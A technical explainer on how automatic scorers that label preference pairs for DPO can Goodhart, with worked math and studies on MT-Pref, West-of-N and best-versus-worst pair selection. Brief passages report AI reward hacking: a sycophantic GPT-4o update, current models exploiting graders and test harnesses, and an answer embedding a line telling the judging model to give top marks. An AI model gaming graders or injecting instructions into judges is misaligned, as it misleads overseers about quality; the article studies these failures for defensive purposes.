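# Goodhart Risks When an Automatic Scorer Generates Training Preferences

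## How automatic scores become training preferences

A language model picks up most of its abilities by predicting text. Developers then adjust its behaviour by comparing two outputs for the same input. They label the better output *chosen* and the worse one *rejected*, and the two together make up a *preference pair*. Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the chosen ones. The method works for translations, chat answers, images and sound. In the early systems people did the comparing, so the method was named reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Increasingly a program does it. We call such a program a *proxy scorer* because its rating of an output stands in for the quality that people care about, though the rating can differ from that quality.

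### One sentence, four translations

Suppose a developer wants to improve a model that translates German into English. One source sentence is *Der Zug hält heute nicht in Ulm* ("The train does not stop in Ulm today"). The developer samples four outputs from the model, with enough randomness that they differ, and runs a scorer on each. The scores below are invented.

| Output | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
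| The train does not stop in Ulm today. | 0.91 | chosen |
| Today the train will not be making a stop in Ulm. | 0.90 | none |
| The train stops in Ulm today. | 0.87 | none |
| The train holds today not in Ulm. | 0.58 | rejected |

The developer keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs as a preference pair and discards the scores. The developer repeats this for thousands of sentences, trains the model on the pairs, and evaluates it on new sentences. Ideally, the evaluation uses a *held-out judge*, meaning people, or failing that another source of judgements, that played no part in making the labels. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) builds its MT-Pref dataset in much the same way, but takes candidates from several translation systems instead of one.

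Discarding the scores after labelling loses the size of the gap between two outputs, so a gap of 0.33 and a gap of 0.01 produce the same label. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) labelled 100,000 pairs of model outputs by always marking the higher-scored one as better. They noted that such labels are miscalibrated because they leave out how confident the scorer was. They also tried sampling the labels, but got noisier results.

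### Why developers replace the human judge

The obvious reason to use AI feedback instead of human feedback is price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of the two, estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. *HRLAIF* (2024) estimated that ranking nine answers to one prompt costs ¥0.32 with a GPT-3.5 model and about ¥150 with three human annotators per pair. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in a passage updated for 2026, puts the cost of a human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of AI feedback at less than $0.01. These estimates cover different tasks, and the 2023 one excludes the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling model, but human feedback costs at least ten times as much as AI feedback in all of them.

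Time can limit human rating more than money does. The linguists whom Agrawal and colleagues hired at $20 an hour needed 10 to 11 hours for 1,000 ratings in one language pair, or about 20 cents a rating. But MT-Pref holds 18,000 pairs, each drawn from up to six translations. At the linguists' pace, rating all of those candidates would take up to about 1,100 hours, and a developer who then changed the candidate systems would have to start again. An automatic scorer can rate the new candidates in much less time.

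According to Lambert, language models became usable as scorers with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He credits UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-made preferences, with starting the boom in the training method described below. He also reports that AI-made preferences have not fully replaced human ones: academic results look comparable, but the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

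### Three families of scorer

A *learned metric* takes an input and an output, sometimes with a human-written reference answer, and returns a number that approximates the rating a person would give. COMET and BLEURT are learned metrics for translation. Scoring a translation against the source text alone, without a reference translation, is called *quality estimation* (QE). QE is convenient for labelling because new source sentences rarely come with a reference. The equivalent for chat is a *reward model*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual construction, a language model with one extra layer on top that turns a prompt and a response into a single number.

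An *embedding-based metric* converts two items, such as a caption and a sound clip, into vectors and measures how close the vectors are. CLAP does this for text and sound, and developers have used it to label audio data for preference training. This doesn't require anyone to rate the clips for quality. The score depends on what the vectors encode.

A *language model used as a judge* takes written instructions, the input and one or more outputs, and returns a grade or a verdict on which output is better. It needs no training on ratings for the task, and a developer can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions.

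A preference pair labeled by COMET has the same form as one labeled by a chat model acting as judge, and the training procedure treats them identically.

### The DPO loss

A common way to train on such pairs is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

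$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}
$$

- $x$ is the input, $y_w$ the chosen output (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to output $y$ for input $x$.
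- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the *reference model*, the model as it stood before preference training. It stays fixed.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. It controls how far the model may drift from the reference model.

The fraction in $h(y)$ is the current probability of output $y$ divided by its probability at the start of training. At the start it is 1 for both outputs, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the correct Ulm translation and halves that of the garbled one. The difference between the two logarithms is now 1.39, and the loss on this pair falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$ or to 0.41 with $\beta = 0.5$. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the model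 has to depart from the reference model to reach a given loss.

The formula comes from an older objective, in which a model earns a reward $r(x,y)$ for each output and pays a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$
\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]
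$$

The penalty is the *KL divergence* between the trained model and the original. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model puts probability on outputs that were unlikely under the original. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on. A model that moves too far from the original will be optimizing a score that is no longer reliable.

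This objective has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the input. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, under which the probability that one output beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The extra term cancels when both outputs have the same input, which leaves the DPO loss. The loss does not compute the KL divergence directly. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the limit enters only implicitly, through the reference model.

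Two properties of the loss matter when labels are faulty. First, it depends only on the difference between the two outputs' log ratios, so training can lower it by making both outputs less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Agrawal and colleagues observed this in one of their translation runs. Second, the loss weights each pair's update by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the log ratio, so the pairs whose labels most disagree with the model's current ordering get the most weight. This is sensible when the labels are right, but if a label is wrong and the model has already learned the correct ordering from other pairs, the mislabeled pair gets more weight than the correctly labeled ones around it.

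When DPO trains on a fixed dataset, no score enters the loss, and the scorer plays no part once the labels exist. In reinforcement learning against a reward model, by contrast, every new output is scored, so training can home in on outputs that the reward model overrates. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such loop, and the scorer's errors affect training only through what the chosen outputs have in common and the rejected ones lack. This gives some protection, but I would not rely on it. If chosen translations drop the word "not" a little more often than rejected ones do, then dropping "not" is among the things the model learns from the labels. Rafailov and colleagues also show that DPO amounts to fitting a reward model whose values are expressed through the language model's own probabilities. When the labels come from a scorer, that reward model is fitted to imitate the scorer's ordering.

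### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved steadily with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down, according to *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020). The economist Charles Goodhart generalized this in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Thomas and Uminsky credit that wording to Strathern (1997), while Lambert credits it to Hoskin (1996) in the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*.

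When a scorer produces the labels, the regularity in Goodhart's law is that high-scoring outputs tend to be good, and the pressure on it comes from selecting outputs by score and training on them. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised model scores better on new examples too, so a test set labelled by the same scorer won't reveal the fall in quality.

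His example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model validated almost anything users told it. A reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the other training signals. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in the comparison tests had preferred it to the previous version.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a measure and a goal can fail. These often occur together.

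*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form, and it affects every imperfect measure. If the score equals true quality plus random error, picking high scores also favors errors that raise the score. For example, among four equally good translations, the one chosen is the one the scorer happened to overrate. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. When very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large differences in quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores.

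*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those on which the relationship between score and quality held. For example, if longer answers were better in the scorer's training data, the chosen label can go to an answer far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised models give very long answers where short ones would have been better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate.

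*Causal* Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so the scorer rewards length, and a model trained on its labels learns to pad. Length itself never helps the reader here, whereas in the extremal case it did help up to a point.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent that exploits the measure for its own goals. For example, someone who supplies candidate answers adds a line telling the judging model to give top marks, and the answer is labelled as chosen. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a scorer themselves. That judgement is now dated, as Lambert describes current models exploiting graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

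### Noise, bias and blind spots

People often lump a scorer's mistakes together as "noisy labels", which hides the differences that matter most for training. A rough decomposition helps. Split true quality into the part that the scorer registers and the part that it misses, $Q = Q_{\text{seen}} + Q_{\text{unseen}}$, and write the score as

$$
S = Q_{\text{seen}} + b\,f + \varepsilon
$$

*Random label noise* comes from $\varepsilon$, error that follows no pattern. The slightly worse translation might win by 0.01 in one pair and lose by 0.01 in the next. Over thousands of pairs these mistakes largely cancel, so they weaken the training signal without changing its direction, and more data helps. Even a deterministic scorer can produce this noise, because its errors can still vary without any pattern from one pair to the next. Scoring the same pair twice won't reveal them, since the label will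 be the same both times.

*Label bias* comes from $b\,f$, where $f$ is some feature other than quality, such as length, and $b$ is the strength of the tilt. Suppose a scorer ranks the wordier Ulm translation above the plain one six times out of ten. Each label is defensible because both translations are fine, but together the labels train the model to be wordy, and collecting more of them makes that effect more reliable. Agrawal and colleagues suspected a similar bias when training on another group's translation preferences made a model's outputs markedly longer. The chosen translations in that dataset were longer on average than the rejected ones. The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook offers the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias.

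A *blind spot* is $Q_{\text{unseen}}$, a kind of error that the scorer does not penalise, or even rewards. In the invented table, "The train stops in Ulm today" scores 0.87, barely below the correct versions, although a passenger who relied on it would wait for a train that does not stop. It has neither the highest nor the lowest score, so it is left out of the preference pair, which then provides no training signal about the missing "not". For another sentence, where the accurate candidates are clumsy, the version without "not" may score highest and become the chosen output. Gao and colleagues connect this kind of failure to a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that, under certain conditions, optimising a proxy that leaves out some relevant features leads to an unbounded loss of true value, whatever the method of optimisation.

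One scorer can have several of these faults at once. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software, then used in at least 22 US states, that relies mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. The software rewards long words, which is a bias. It also does not detect whether an essay makes sense, a blind spot that lets computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words score well.

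A labeller's accuracy doesn't show whether its errors are random or systematic. In *HRLAIF*, a basic AI labeller agreed with the correct preference on only 55.55% of maths prompts, and a multi-stage labelling procedure raised that to 80%. If the remaining 20% of labels are wrong at random, they will slow training, but if they are wrong because the labeller misses one particular kind of faulty step, the model will learn that the step is acceptable.

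## What picking the best-scored and worst-scored outputs does to errors

How often a scorer's labels are wrong depends partly on which outputs the developer pairs. A scorer that cannot distinguish between two good translations may still distinguish a good one from a garbled one, which is the argument for pairing the highest-scored output with the lowest-scored and discarding the rest. This practice is still current. In *BEACON* (2025), a paper on sampling responses more efficiently, the standard procedure scores 16 responses per prompt with a reward model and pairs the top one with the bottom one, skipping a prompt only if all 16 scores are identical. The drawback is that an output can rank first or last because of its quality or because of the scorer's error, and the developer sees only the score, which combines the two.

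### How well the metrics matched the linguists

MT-Pref is a useful case because Agrawal and colleagues compared their candidate scorers with people before building the dataset. They took 200 English sentences to translate into German and 200 Chinese sentences to translate into English from the 2023 test sets of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Five systems translated each sentence: Google Translate, GPT-4, two sizes of the translation model TowerInstruct, and ALMA-13B-R. One linguist per language pair read all five translations of a sentence and rated each from 0 to 100, with ties allowed. For German, the metric xCOMET-XL ranks ALMA-13B-R, which was itself trained on preferences generated by metrics, second of the five, while the linguist's ratings put it fourth.

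The translations were close in quality, which makes this a hard test. The systems' average ratings for German were between 83 and 88 and did not differ significantly. The linguists gave equal marks to about 10% of the English–German pairs and 25% of the Chinese–English pairs.

The best scorer overall was the average of two sizes of xCOMET, a learned metric that here scored translations using only the source sentence. Its Spearman correlation with the linguist, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.33 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English. Agrawal and colleagues also counted how often its top pick was among the translations the linguist rated best. Those rates look less impressive when compared with what simpler rules would achieve.

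| Rule for picking the best of five | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Highest xCOMET score | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| Any system at random | 26% | 39% |
| Always the same system | 33% (GPT-4) | 57% (Google Translate) |

The last two rows are arithmetic on the published counts of how often each system was among the linguist's best. The counts add up to 264 and 392, more than 200 because several translations could share the top mark, so a random pick succeeds in 264 and 392 cases out of 1,000. (The published percentages for the metrics fit 198 and 191 sentences better than 200. On those totals the random rates would be 27% and 41%, and Google Translate's would be 60%.)

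The metric's hit rate is higher in Chinese–English, but it beats chance by only about 10 points there, compared with about 21 in English–German. Always choosing Google Translate, regardless of the text, would have done better in Chinese–English. That rule relies on hindsight, since the same linguist's ratings show which system to pick. It would also make poor training data, because the model would learn to copy Google Translate. But its success shows that a metric can look useful and still miss much of what separates one translation from another.

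It's hard to know how much of the shortfall comes from the metric. Each language pair had only one linguist, so there is no way to tell how often a second linguist would have picked the same best translation. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in the linguist's own choices.

### From the test to 18,000 pairs

Agrawal and colleagues then used the xCOMET average to label the dataset. They collected about 1,000 text segments in each of ten languages, all from after July 2022. Six systems translated the segments in 18 directions, all to or from English. They paired the highest- and lowest-scored translations of each segment. Some directions had fewer than six candidates, because ALMA-13B supports only a few languages and the researchers threw out the Korean-to-English and Chinese-to-English output of another system, NLLB-54B, which often hallucinated.

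NLLB-54B supplied about 46% of the rejected translations, while GPT-4, Google Translate and the two TowerInstruct models supplied most of the chosen ones in fairly even shares. NLLB-54B was not among the five systems the linguists rated, so nobody had checked the metric on the losing system in nearly half the pairs. Those labels are probably right more often than the 47% hit rate would suggest, since a weaker system is easier to spot. A model may also learn less from them, because it can learn to avoid NLLB's typical faults without learning what makes one good translation better than another.

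The preference dataset only requires the scorer to put two outputs from opposite ends of the ranking in the right order. This is easier than finding the best of five, and a weak scorer can do it surprisingly well.

### What a correlation of 0.34 is worth

Suppose a scorer rates $n$ outputs for the same input. Write its score as $M = G + \text{error}$, where $G$ is true quality, and measure $M$ and $G$ in standard deviations from their own averages. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

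$$
G = \rho M + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,
$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $M$. Choosing an output for its high score gives no information about $Z$, which therefore averages zero among the winners. What remains is

$$
\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{top}}] = \rho\, e_n,
$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. By symmetry the lowest-scored output has an expected quality of $-\rho\,e_n$.

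For six candidates, $e_n$ is 1.27, and for 200 it is about 2.74, by the formula in Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. If $\rho = 0.34$, the Pearson correlation that xCOMET reached in English–German, the top-scored of six candidates is better than the average candidate by 0.34 × 1.27, or 0.43 standard deviations of true quality. With a perfect scorer, the gain would be 1.27 standard deviations.

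The chance that the pair is in the right order follows from the same equation. Subtracting the loser's quality from the winner's gives a signal of $\rho R$, where $R$ is the distance between the highest and lowest scores, plus noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}$. Hence

$$
P(\text{correct}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho R}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)\right],
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With six candidates $R$ averages 2.53, so the signal is 0.86 against noise of 1.33, and about 74% of the labels are correct.

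| Candidates per input | Expected quality of the chosen output | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.19 | 61% |
| 6 | +0.43 | 74% |
| 16 | +0.60 | 81% |
| 64 | +0.80 | 88% |
| 200 | +0.93 | 92% |

Under these assumptions, adding candidates always makes the preference labels more accurate. A scorer that is only slightly better than chance at ranking two random outputs gets nine in ten labels right when each pair consists of the best-scored and worst-scored of 200 outputs. This is the best argument for using weak scorers, and it explains how a metric with a correlation of 0.34 could produce a useful dataset.

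If the scorer's errors are unrelated to true quality, the same calculation shows that only $\rho^2$ of the winner's lead in score, here 12%, comes from quality. The other 88% is error in the winner's favour, whether there are six candidates or 200. The pair is usually in the right order, but the size of the score gap is a poor measure of the difference in quality.

Picking the best-scored and worst-scored outputs also amplifies bias in the labels. Suppose a scorer's ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with length, and length is not part of quality. With six candidates, the chosen output is on average half a standard deviation longer than the rejected one, and with 200 it is 1.1 standard deviations longer. Drawing more candidates widens the quality and length gaps by the same factor, so the labels become more accurate while their bias towards length becomes more visible.

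Everything in the table also assumes that the relationship between score and quality stays the same at the extremes, and that assumption is weak. When errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large ones are not especially rare, the highest scores can be mostly mistakes. A blind spot in the scorer can have the same effect. If one output in a hundred contains a flaw that the scorer rewards so heavily that the output beats all others, such an output will appear in 6% of batches of six and 87% of batches of 200. A developer who checked the labels with six candidates per batch would consider the flaw a nuisance, but with 200 it would determine most of the chosen outputs.

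### Experiments with more candidates

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested the favourable half of this argument by training reward models on best-and-worst pairs. Their initial scorer agreed with held-out human preferences about summaries 72.5% of the time. When it labelled two random outputs per prompt, adding its labels to the human ones lowered the new reward model's accuracy from 70.9% to 70.2%. Pairing the best and worst of 64 outputs instead raised accuracy to 72.5%. GPT-4, used to check the labels, also rated them more accurate as the number of candidates grew.

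Pace and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If the scorer's stated probability that one output beats another is never off by more than $\epsilon$, then with enough candidates the label is correct with a probability of at least $1-2\epsilon$, or 80% for $\epsilon = 0.1$. This error limit must hold for every pair, so one large error can void the guarantee. Suppose a scorer is 95% sure that the fluent translation without "not" is better, when a reader would prefer it only 5% of the time. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.9 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Pace and colleagues warned that a large enough batch might start to exploit the scorer's errors, but they saw no sign of this with batches of up to 64 candidates.

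A later experiment in a different setting did find a downturn. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) trained chat models directly on the pairs with DPO and varied the number of responses per prompt. It measured success by length-controlled win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judging language model prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's, adjusted for answer length. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored gave a win rate of 45.23% with 5 responses per prompt and 46.88% with 20. The rate fell to 42.98% with 60 and stayed about there with 200 (43.11%) and 400 (42.01%). Under the normal model, the labels should have kept improving as the number of responses grew.

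*Finding the Sweet Spot* tested which end of the ranking caused the problem by selecting seven responses to each prompt: the highest-scored, the lowest-scored, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations above and below it. It built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained a model on each dataset. Four of the 21 results are enough to show which end was responsible.

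| Chosen response | Rejected: minimum | Rejected: two s.d. below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 43.11% | 48.12% |
| Two s.d. above the mean | 42.63% | 48.18% |

Changing the chosen response makes almost no difference within a column, but using a milder rejected response adds five points or more across a row. In a normal distribution, the response two standard deviations above the mean would be about the fourth or fifth best of 200, so the two chosen responses were probably close to each other.

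Replacing the top-scored responses didn't help, which counts against the most obvious Goodhart explanation, that those responses were bad because the scorer overrated them. The scorer could still have made errors at the bottom, for example by giving the lowest score to a good answer in an unusual format. DPO would then push the model away from that answer. Nobody can say how often this happened without human ratings of the lowest-scored responses.

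A likelier explanation, though the experiment does not prove it, is that the worst of 200 responses is often too bad to teach the model much. It may be cut off halfway or repeat the same text over and over. A label that prefers a good answer to gibberish is correct, but the model rarely produces gibberish, so it gains little from learning to avoid it. The DPO loss makes this worse because a pair loses its weight in training once the model clearly separates the two outputs. Easy pairs therefore take up space in the dataset without helping the model learn how a good answer differs from a mediocre one.

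*Finding the Sweet Spot* attributes the decline to overfitting, which fits this picture. A model can reach a low training loss on very easy pairs by learning to recognize the broken responses, and that may not improve its ordinary answers. If this is right, the 92% label accuracy in the normal model is the wrong measure, because it counts how many pairs are in the right order and not how much a model can learn from them. Under the same normal model, pairs at two standard deviations either side of the mean would be in the right order only about 85% of the time, yet they trained the better Llama model.

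The result does not hold for every model. With Mistral-Instruct, pairing the highest-scored output with the lowest-scored one gave a win rate of 33.49%, and pairing outputs two standard deviations above and below the mean gave 32.62%. A gap of less than a point could easily be chance, but the second pairing clearly did not bring a five-point gain. A language model also judged the outputs, and its biases may overlap with the scorer's, so human judges might have found a larger drop or none.

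### Which half of the pair matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen response matters most and the quality of the rejected one matters little. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst, then trained a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters on different combinations of tiers. Before DPO, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%.

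On their larger dataset, they first kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The win rate rose from 25.8% with a low-tier chosen response to 36.5% with the best. They then kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. The win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. It was highest when the worst response was rejected, even though that choice hurt Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the other experiment.

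The number of candidates probably accounts for most of the conflict. The worst of five responses is much less extreme than the worst of 200. In a normal distribution, it lies on average a little over one standard deviation below the mean, well inside the range that worked in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. That paper also found that the method did no harm with 5 or 20 responses. The candidates differed too, since Pan and colleagues mixed responses from several models. Their finding that the rejected response hardly matters may hold only until that response becomes absurd.

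They also ran a cleaner test of the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. When they kept the chosen responses the same and widened the gap by swapping in different rejected ones, the gain was only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant gained 7.1 to 8.7 points. This suggests that a large score gap is useful mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen response.

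Their mathematical account of this assumes that DPO has converged with unlimited data and training. An output's probability then depends on the reference model and on the ratio between how often that output is chosen and how often it is rejected. Two sets of rejected responses that differ only in outputs that are almost never chosen therefore lead to much the same model. By that reasoning, even gibberish should be harmless as a rejected response. The drop in *Finding the Sweet Spot* suggests that real training runs, with finite data and a model that can overfit, don't always match this ideal case.

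"Quality" in these experiments means a reward model's score, and the win rate is again based on a language model's judgments. The finding still matters for anyone who relies on an automatic scorer, because if a trained model mostly resembles its chosen outputs, it will learn whatever the scorer overrates at the top of the ranking. The Llama results don't contradict this, because replacing the top-scored output with one ranked close to it doesn't remove the scorer biases that affect both.

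A reasonable default is to take the chosen output from near the top of a moderately large batch and the rejected one from the lower part of the ranking, but not the very bottom. Developers who sample hundreds of outputs per prompt should compare several choices of rejected output rather than assume the lowest-scored one is best.

### What training on MT-Pref achieved

MT-Pref uses at most six candidates, far fewer than the number at which the trouble began, and its results are mostly good. Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct-7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, using several methods. They favoured contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adds a term for imitating the chosen output.

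They then used the linguists' ratings to check how often the model gave a higher probability to the translation a linguist had rated best than to the one rated worst. Before CPO, the model did so for 53.25% of the sentences, just above the 50% expected by chance. After CPO, this rose to 59.50%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 400 sentences, which would mean an increase from 213 correct to 238.

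Most of that came from the chosen translations. Ordinary fine-tuning on them, without the rejected translations, reached 58.50%, or 234 of 400 sentences. This agrees with the finding of Pan and colleagues. The contrast between good and bad outputs, which preference pairs are meant to provide, therefore accounts for about four sentences. The larger TowerInstruct-13B also scored 59.50% before any preference training.

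This is stronger evidence than a metric's score because people supplied the ratings. However, the test was not fully held out, since Agrawal and colleagues had used the same ratings to select their scorer. It also measures whether the model can rank other systems' translations, not whether it can write good ones.

The model's own translations were scored only automatically. On the WMT test sets, CPO raised the average COMET score from 84.32 to 85.05 for translation out of English, close to the 85.17 of the model almost twice its size, and from 82.77 to 83.14 for translation into English. COMET is related to the scorer that made the labels, so some of this rise may reflect biases the two metrics share. chrF, a much simpler metric that counts character sequences shared with a human reference, also rose, but by only about 0.7 points both into and out of English. Adding more data kept helping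 translation out of English up to the full 1,000 pairs per direction, but the gains into English levelled off at 400.

Choosing the scorer with the help of linguists seems to have helped a little. When Agrawal and colleagues relabelled the same translations with another combination of metrics that had agreed less well with the linguists, the COMET score for translation out of English was 84.86 instead of 85.05. This difference is small and was measured by a metric from the same family, so it is weak evidence that the extra work is worthwhile.

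Plain DPO, which has no imitation term, matched CPO's 59.50% agreement with the linguists and scored higher than the untrained model on all three learned metrics. But its chrF score for translations out of English fell from 52.25 to 49.90. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the model had become better at telling good translations from bad, but not necessarily at producing good ones. chrF can also drop when a good translation is worded differently from the reference. The researchers acknowledge that only a human evaluation could confirm how well the trained models match what people want, and no linguist rated the new translations.

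## How training magnifies a small bias in the labels

The scorer behind MT-Pref often disagreed with the linguists but still produced useful labels, probably because many of its errors were not systematic. A much smaller error can do more harm if it always favors the same kind of output.

If a scorer judges pairs of equally good translations, one wordy and one plain, and its errors are random, the wordy version wins about half the time. In 10,000 pairs it wins about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the scorer is slightly biased and the wordy version wins 51% of the time, a hundred pairs would not reveal the bias. But the surplus of wordy winners is two standard deviations in 10,000 pairs and twenty in a million, because the surplus grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the random error grows only with the square root.

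Training then turns the tilt in the labels into a larger tilt in the model. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons that output $y_1$ wins against $y_2$. The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta[h(y_1)-h(y_2)])=p$, which means that

$$
\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.
$$

When $p$ is one half, the last factor is 1, and the model keeps the proportions it started with. The table gives the factor for other values.

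| Share of labels won by the wordy version | Factor at β = 0.5 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 51% | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 55% | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 2.25 | 58 |

At β = 0.1, a scorer that picks the wordier of two outputs 60% of the time would make the model's ratio of wordy to plain outputs 58 times what it was before training. This is the limit with unlimited data and training time, and real runs stop well short of it. The formula also assumes that the same two outputs are compared repeatedly, which rarely happens. But a language model generalizes across similar sentences, so the same bias across thousands of different pairs has much the same effect.

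Random label errors cannot reverse which output is preferred, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. They only move $p$, the probability that the better output wins, towards one half. For example, if the better output would win 90% of the time, flipping a fifth of all labels at random lowers that to 74%.

### The distribution that training aims for

The exponent $1/\beta$ comes from the KL-limited objective behind DPO. For a single input, the objective is

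$$
J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1.
$$

Consider moving a little probability from one output to another. If $\pi$ is already the best distribution, no such move can improve $J$, so the derivative of $J$ must have the same value for every output:

$$
r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta = \text{constant}.
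$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$
\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.
$$

Gans (2026) analyzes this result, known as exponential tilting, in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* and proves that if the reward equals true quality, the tilt can only raise average quality. When the reward differs from true quality, the tilt can also magnify the scorer's errors. It multiplies the probability ratio of any two outputs by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, since $Z$ cancels. If a scorer overrates one of two equally good outputs by 0.02, the ratio shifts in that output's favor by a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.1, 7.4 at β = 0.01 and about 22,000 at β = 0.002.

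### A scorer that is right about almost everything

An example from Gans shows how this affects quality. The reference model gives one of three answers to a prompt, a good one 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability, the chance that a user would accept them, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the bad answer, which makes the rewards 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The bad answer's reward is only 0.02 higher than the good one's.

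Gans gives the starting acceptability and its limit as β shrinks. The tilt formula supplies the values in between.

| β | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Mean proxy reward | Mean acceptability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
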